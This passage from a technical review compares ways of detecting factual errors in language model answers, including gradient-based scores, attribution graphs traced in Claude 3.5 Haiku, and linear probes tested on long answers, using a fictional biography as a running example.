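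A researcher could adapt the method to a biography by treating each name, place and date as a separate query, with the preceding text as context, so that "Gothenburg" would get its own score. The researcher would have to decide whether to add noise only to the user's request or also to the model's earlier sentences. Noise in the sentence about Lindqvarn's doctorate might greatly change the score for "Uppsala". The original experiments used one question and one entity at a time, so their results don't help with this decision.

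### Scoring the question instead of the answer

*Grad Detect* uses the direction of gradients and discards their length, which removes the most obvious influence of confidence. It also takes the unusual step of computing the gradient of the loss on a fixed one-word reply to each question, either "Sure" or "Unfortunately", instead of on the model's own answer.

The researchers began with questions that the model had answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined to answer. They averaged the gradients in each group, layer by layer, to get three reference directions. For a new question, the method measures the cosine between the question's gradient and each reference direction in every layer. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples, uses these cosines to predict whether the model's answer is right.

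Across eleven models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions, the classifier was right 71% to 78% of the time. The researchers balanced the classes, so guessing would have been right half the time. The AUROC was 0.78 to 0.86. On TriviaQA, it was 0.81 to 0.86, compared with 0.73 to 0.79 for the model's confidence and 0.69 to 0.77 for a classifier trained on hidden states. The same gradients predicted with 94% to 99% accuracy whether the model would decline to answer, but that doesn't help check the claims it does make.

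These results are better evidence than the EPGS tests that gradients contain information beyond confidence, but it is less clear what that information is. The classifier may detect weak knowledge, or it may partly recognise the kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, such as those about obscure people. The signal is also present outside the layers where the answer becomes fixed. A version of the classifier using only the first five layers kept 96% to 97% of the full accuracy, compared with 98% to 99% for the last five.

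The comparison with hidden states is also uncertain because that classifier used only the last layer. *CausalGaze* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA for a hidden-state classifier with Llama-2-7B, in a different setup. Its results also give a rough measure of how much gradients add to a strong detector. The paper's method represents hidden states and attention links as a graph and uses the gradients of the detector's own loss to strengthen or weaken the links. On Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B, the method's AUROC was 0.0002 to 0.029 higher than that of an earlier graph detector without this step.

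*Grad Detect* can't locate the false claims in a long answer. Its score depends only on the question and the model, so two different answers to the same question get the same score. If the user asks for a biography of Lindqvarn, all eight claims in the answer share one score, even though only two are false.

Turning each claim into its own question would solve only part of the problem, because any method that scores isolated questions will miss errors that appear only in the longer text. The question "Where did Edda Lindqvarn die?" might produce a useful warning. But the biography says she taught at Uppsala, and when asked where she taught, the model correctly answers "Lund", so an accurate detector should report no problem with that question. The paper leaves open-ended writing to future work.

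### Tracing a false answer through the model

A warning score is one number, and it doesn't explain why the model failed to detect the gap in its knowledge. Researchers at Anthropic used derivatives inside a model to investigate this. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which produces a diagram called an attribution graph.

They first train a substitute for part of the model. It replaces the neurons, which often respond to many unrelated things, with a much larger set of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "Texas" or "say a capital". For a given prompt, the researchers then hold fixed the attention pattern, which determines how information moves between words, and the normalisation, which rescales the model's internal numbers. With these fixed, the direct effect of one feature on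 another is linear:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of the source feature, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the derivative of the target feature's input with respect to that activity. If the source feature has an activity of 2 and the derivative is −0.5, the source feature lowers the target's input by 1.

This is the same kind of product as gradient times input, but applied to internal features instead of words. The arithmetic is exact for changes of any size, not just the small ones that derivatives usually describe, as long as the fixed parts stay fixed and no feature in between switches on or off. However, the substitute may work differently from the real model.

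In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it couldn't find a record of him. The graph traced this reply to "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. When they asked about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball".

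The researchers then examined a real error. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that he didn't write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The model also declined, without any intervention, when asked about a less famous researcher, Josh Batson, but activating the same features made it invent an answer. The model probably recognised Karpathy's name and treated this as a sign that it could answer.

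*Do I Know This Entity?* (2025) had reached a similar conclusion using a different way of extracting features. It found directions in the hidden states that indicate whether a model recognises an athlete or a film, and showed that these directions affect the model's behaviour.

This account would fit an error in which the model knows a subject's name but not the fact it needs. But it doesn't show that the model lacked the knowledge in Karpathy's case, since it may have learned the titles of his papers and failed to recall them. The graph mainly explains why the model answered at all. Why it chose that paper is easier to explain, since both the paper and Karpathy are strongly associated with the same field.

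Lindsey and colleagues also say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Some interventions failed. For example, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Interesting effects required changes that were large compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism.

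Longer text makes all of this harder. The number of connections can reach millions even for a short prompt, and it grows with the length of the text. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses a fifth of the explained behaviour, but hundreds of nodes may remain for a person to interpret. Each false word in a biography would need its own graph. Because the attention pattern is fixed, the graph wouldn't explain why the model attended to "Uppsala" in the sentence about Lindqvarn's doctorate, and that attention may have caused the error about her teaching post. Ameisen and colleagues also tested substitutes for a smaller model. Without corrections, the largest substitute predicted the same next word as the original in only half of the cases they tested, though they had excluded the easiest words.

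### Detectors tested on long answers

Gradient detectors have to compete with simpler methods, some of which researchers have tested on long text. The best comparison comes from Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies the hidden state at each token by a list of learned weights and converts the result into a probability:

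$$p_i = \sigma(w^\top h_i + b)$$

Here $h_i$ is the hidden state, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, so "Gothenburg" and the other details in a biography would each get a separate warning. To create training data, the researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label the names, dates, places and citations in thousands of long answers. A second version, called a LoRA probe, also makes small trainable changes to the model.

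One of the rival methods was semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. If six of ten answers give Gothenburg as the place of Lindqvarn's death, three give Stockholm and one gives Malmö, the entropy is about 0.90. If all ten give Gothenburg, the entropy is zero and the method misses the error.

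The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. LongFact contains general requests for detailed factual answers, and HealthBench contains medical requests kept out of training. The last column is the share of false entities each method caught on LongFact when it wrongly flagged 10% of supported entities.

| Detector | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA (short answers) | False entities caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
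| Uncertainty about the next token | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 30% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 65% |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 72% |

The uncertainty-based methods did much worse on long answers, so a good score on TriviaQA is a poor guide to how well a detector will do on a biography. EPGS and *Grad Detect* have both been tested only on questions with short answers. The length of the training examples also matters. When tested on long text, Llama-3.1-8B probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than those trained on long answers, no matter how many short examples they had. Probes trained on long text lost less than 0.05 on short answers.

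Even the best probe would raise many false alarms. If a long answer contained 100 entities and 20 were false, the LoRA probe would catch about 14 of them and wrongly flag 8 of the other 80 at this setting. Obeso and colleagues don't consider that reliable enough for practical use. Their automatic labels are also imperfect and matched a human annotator's in 84% of 50 cases.

The probes mainly target false entities, such as invented people or citations, but Obeso and colleagues warn that many factual errors connect real things in the wrong way. Both mistakes in the Lindqvarn biography are of this kind, since Gothenburg and Uppsala are real places. The labelling process sometimes marked such errors, but the overall scores don't show how often the probes detected them. EPGS may have an advantage here because it measures the model's response to a name in a particular context, whether or not the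 name is real.

Running a linear probe takes almost no extra computation, since the model has already produced the hidden states. On TriviaQA with Llama-3-8B, EPGS took about 2.4 times as long as a simple score based on the model's word probabilities, but only about a tenth as long as Eigenscore and Effective Rank. *Grad Detect* raises total computation to 1.5 to 2 times that of ordinary use, while semantic entropy with ten samples raises it to about ten times. Adapting EPGS to score every entity in a biography would require a separate gradient computation for each one. However, EPGS needs no labelled examples, while a probe does, and labelling long answers is expensive.

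Probes can partly avoid that expense by reusing labels from other models' answers. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for Mistral-Small-24B on answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, and its AUROC was within 0.02 of that of a probe trained on Mistral's own answers. Transfer between languages is harder. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) trained detectors on the internal signals of six models. For all six, the detectors did worse when trained in English and tested in Arabic, or the reverse.

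### What the probes detect

Obeso and colleagues also used probes attached to one model to check text written by another. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when each model checked its own text. This raises a doubt about what the probes measure, because the reading model's hidden states can't directly show what the writing model had learned. The probe may respond to features of the text, such as an implausibly specific citation, or to a conflict with what the reading model had learned. Either signal is useful for finding false claims, but it doesn't show that the writing model was missing a fact.

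In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) relied on this ability deliberately. They had a separate model read a passage followed by a sentence, and used a linear probe to detect whether the passage supported the sentence. The probe's F1 reached 0.99 on news summaries with invented details and 0.84 on stories with logical contradictions. They used gradient times activation only to explain the probe, and traced its signal mostly to a small number of late layers in the reading model.

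That may be a better role for gradients, but no one has yet done the direct comparison. Obeso and colleagues released labelled long answers from Llama-3.1-8B, whose parameters are public. A researcher could compute an EPGS score for each entity and compare it with a linear probe's score, the entity's probability and its position in the answer. Asking the model about the flagged claims again in several wordings would then show how many come from missing knowledge and how many from recall failures, a distinction that none of the detectors described here makes.
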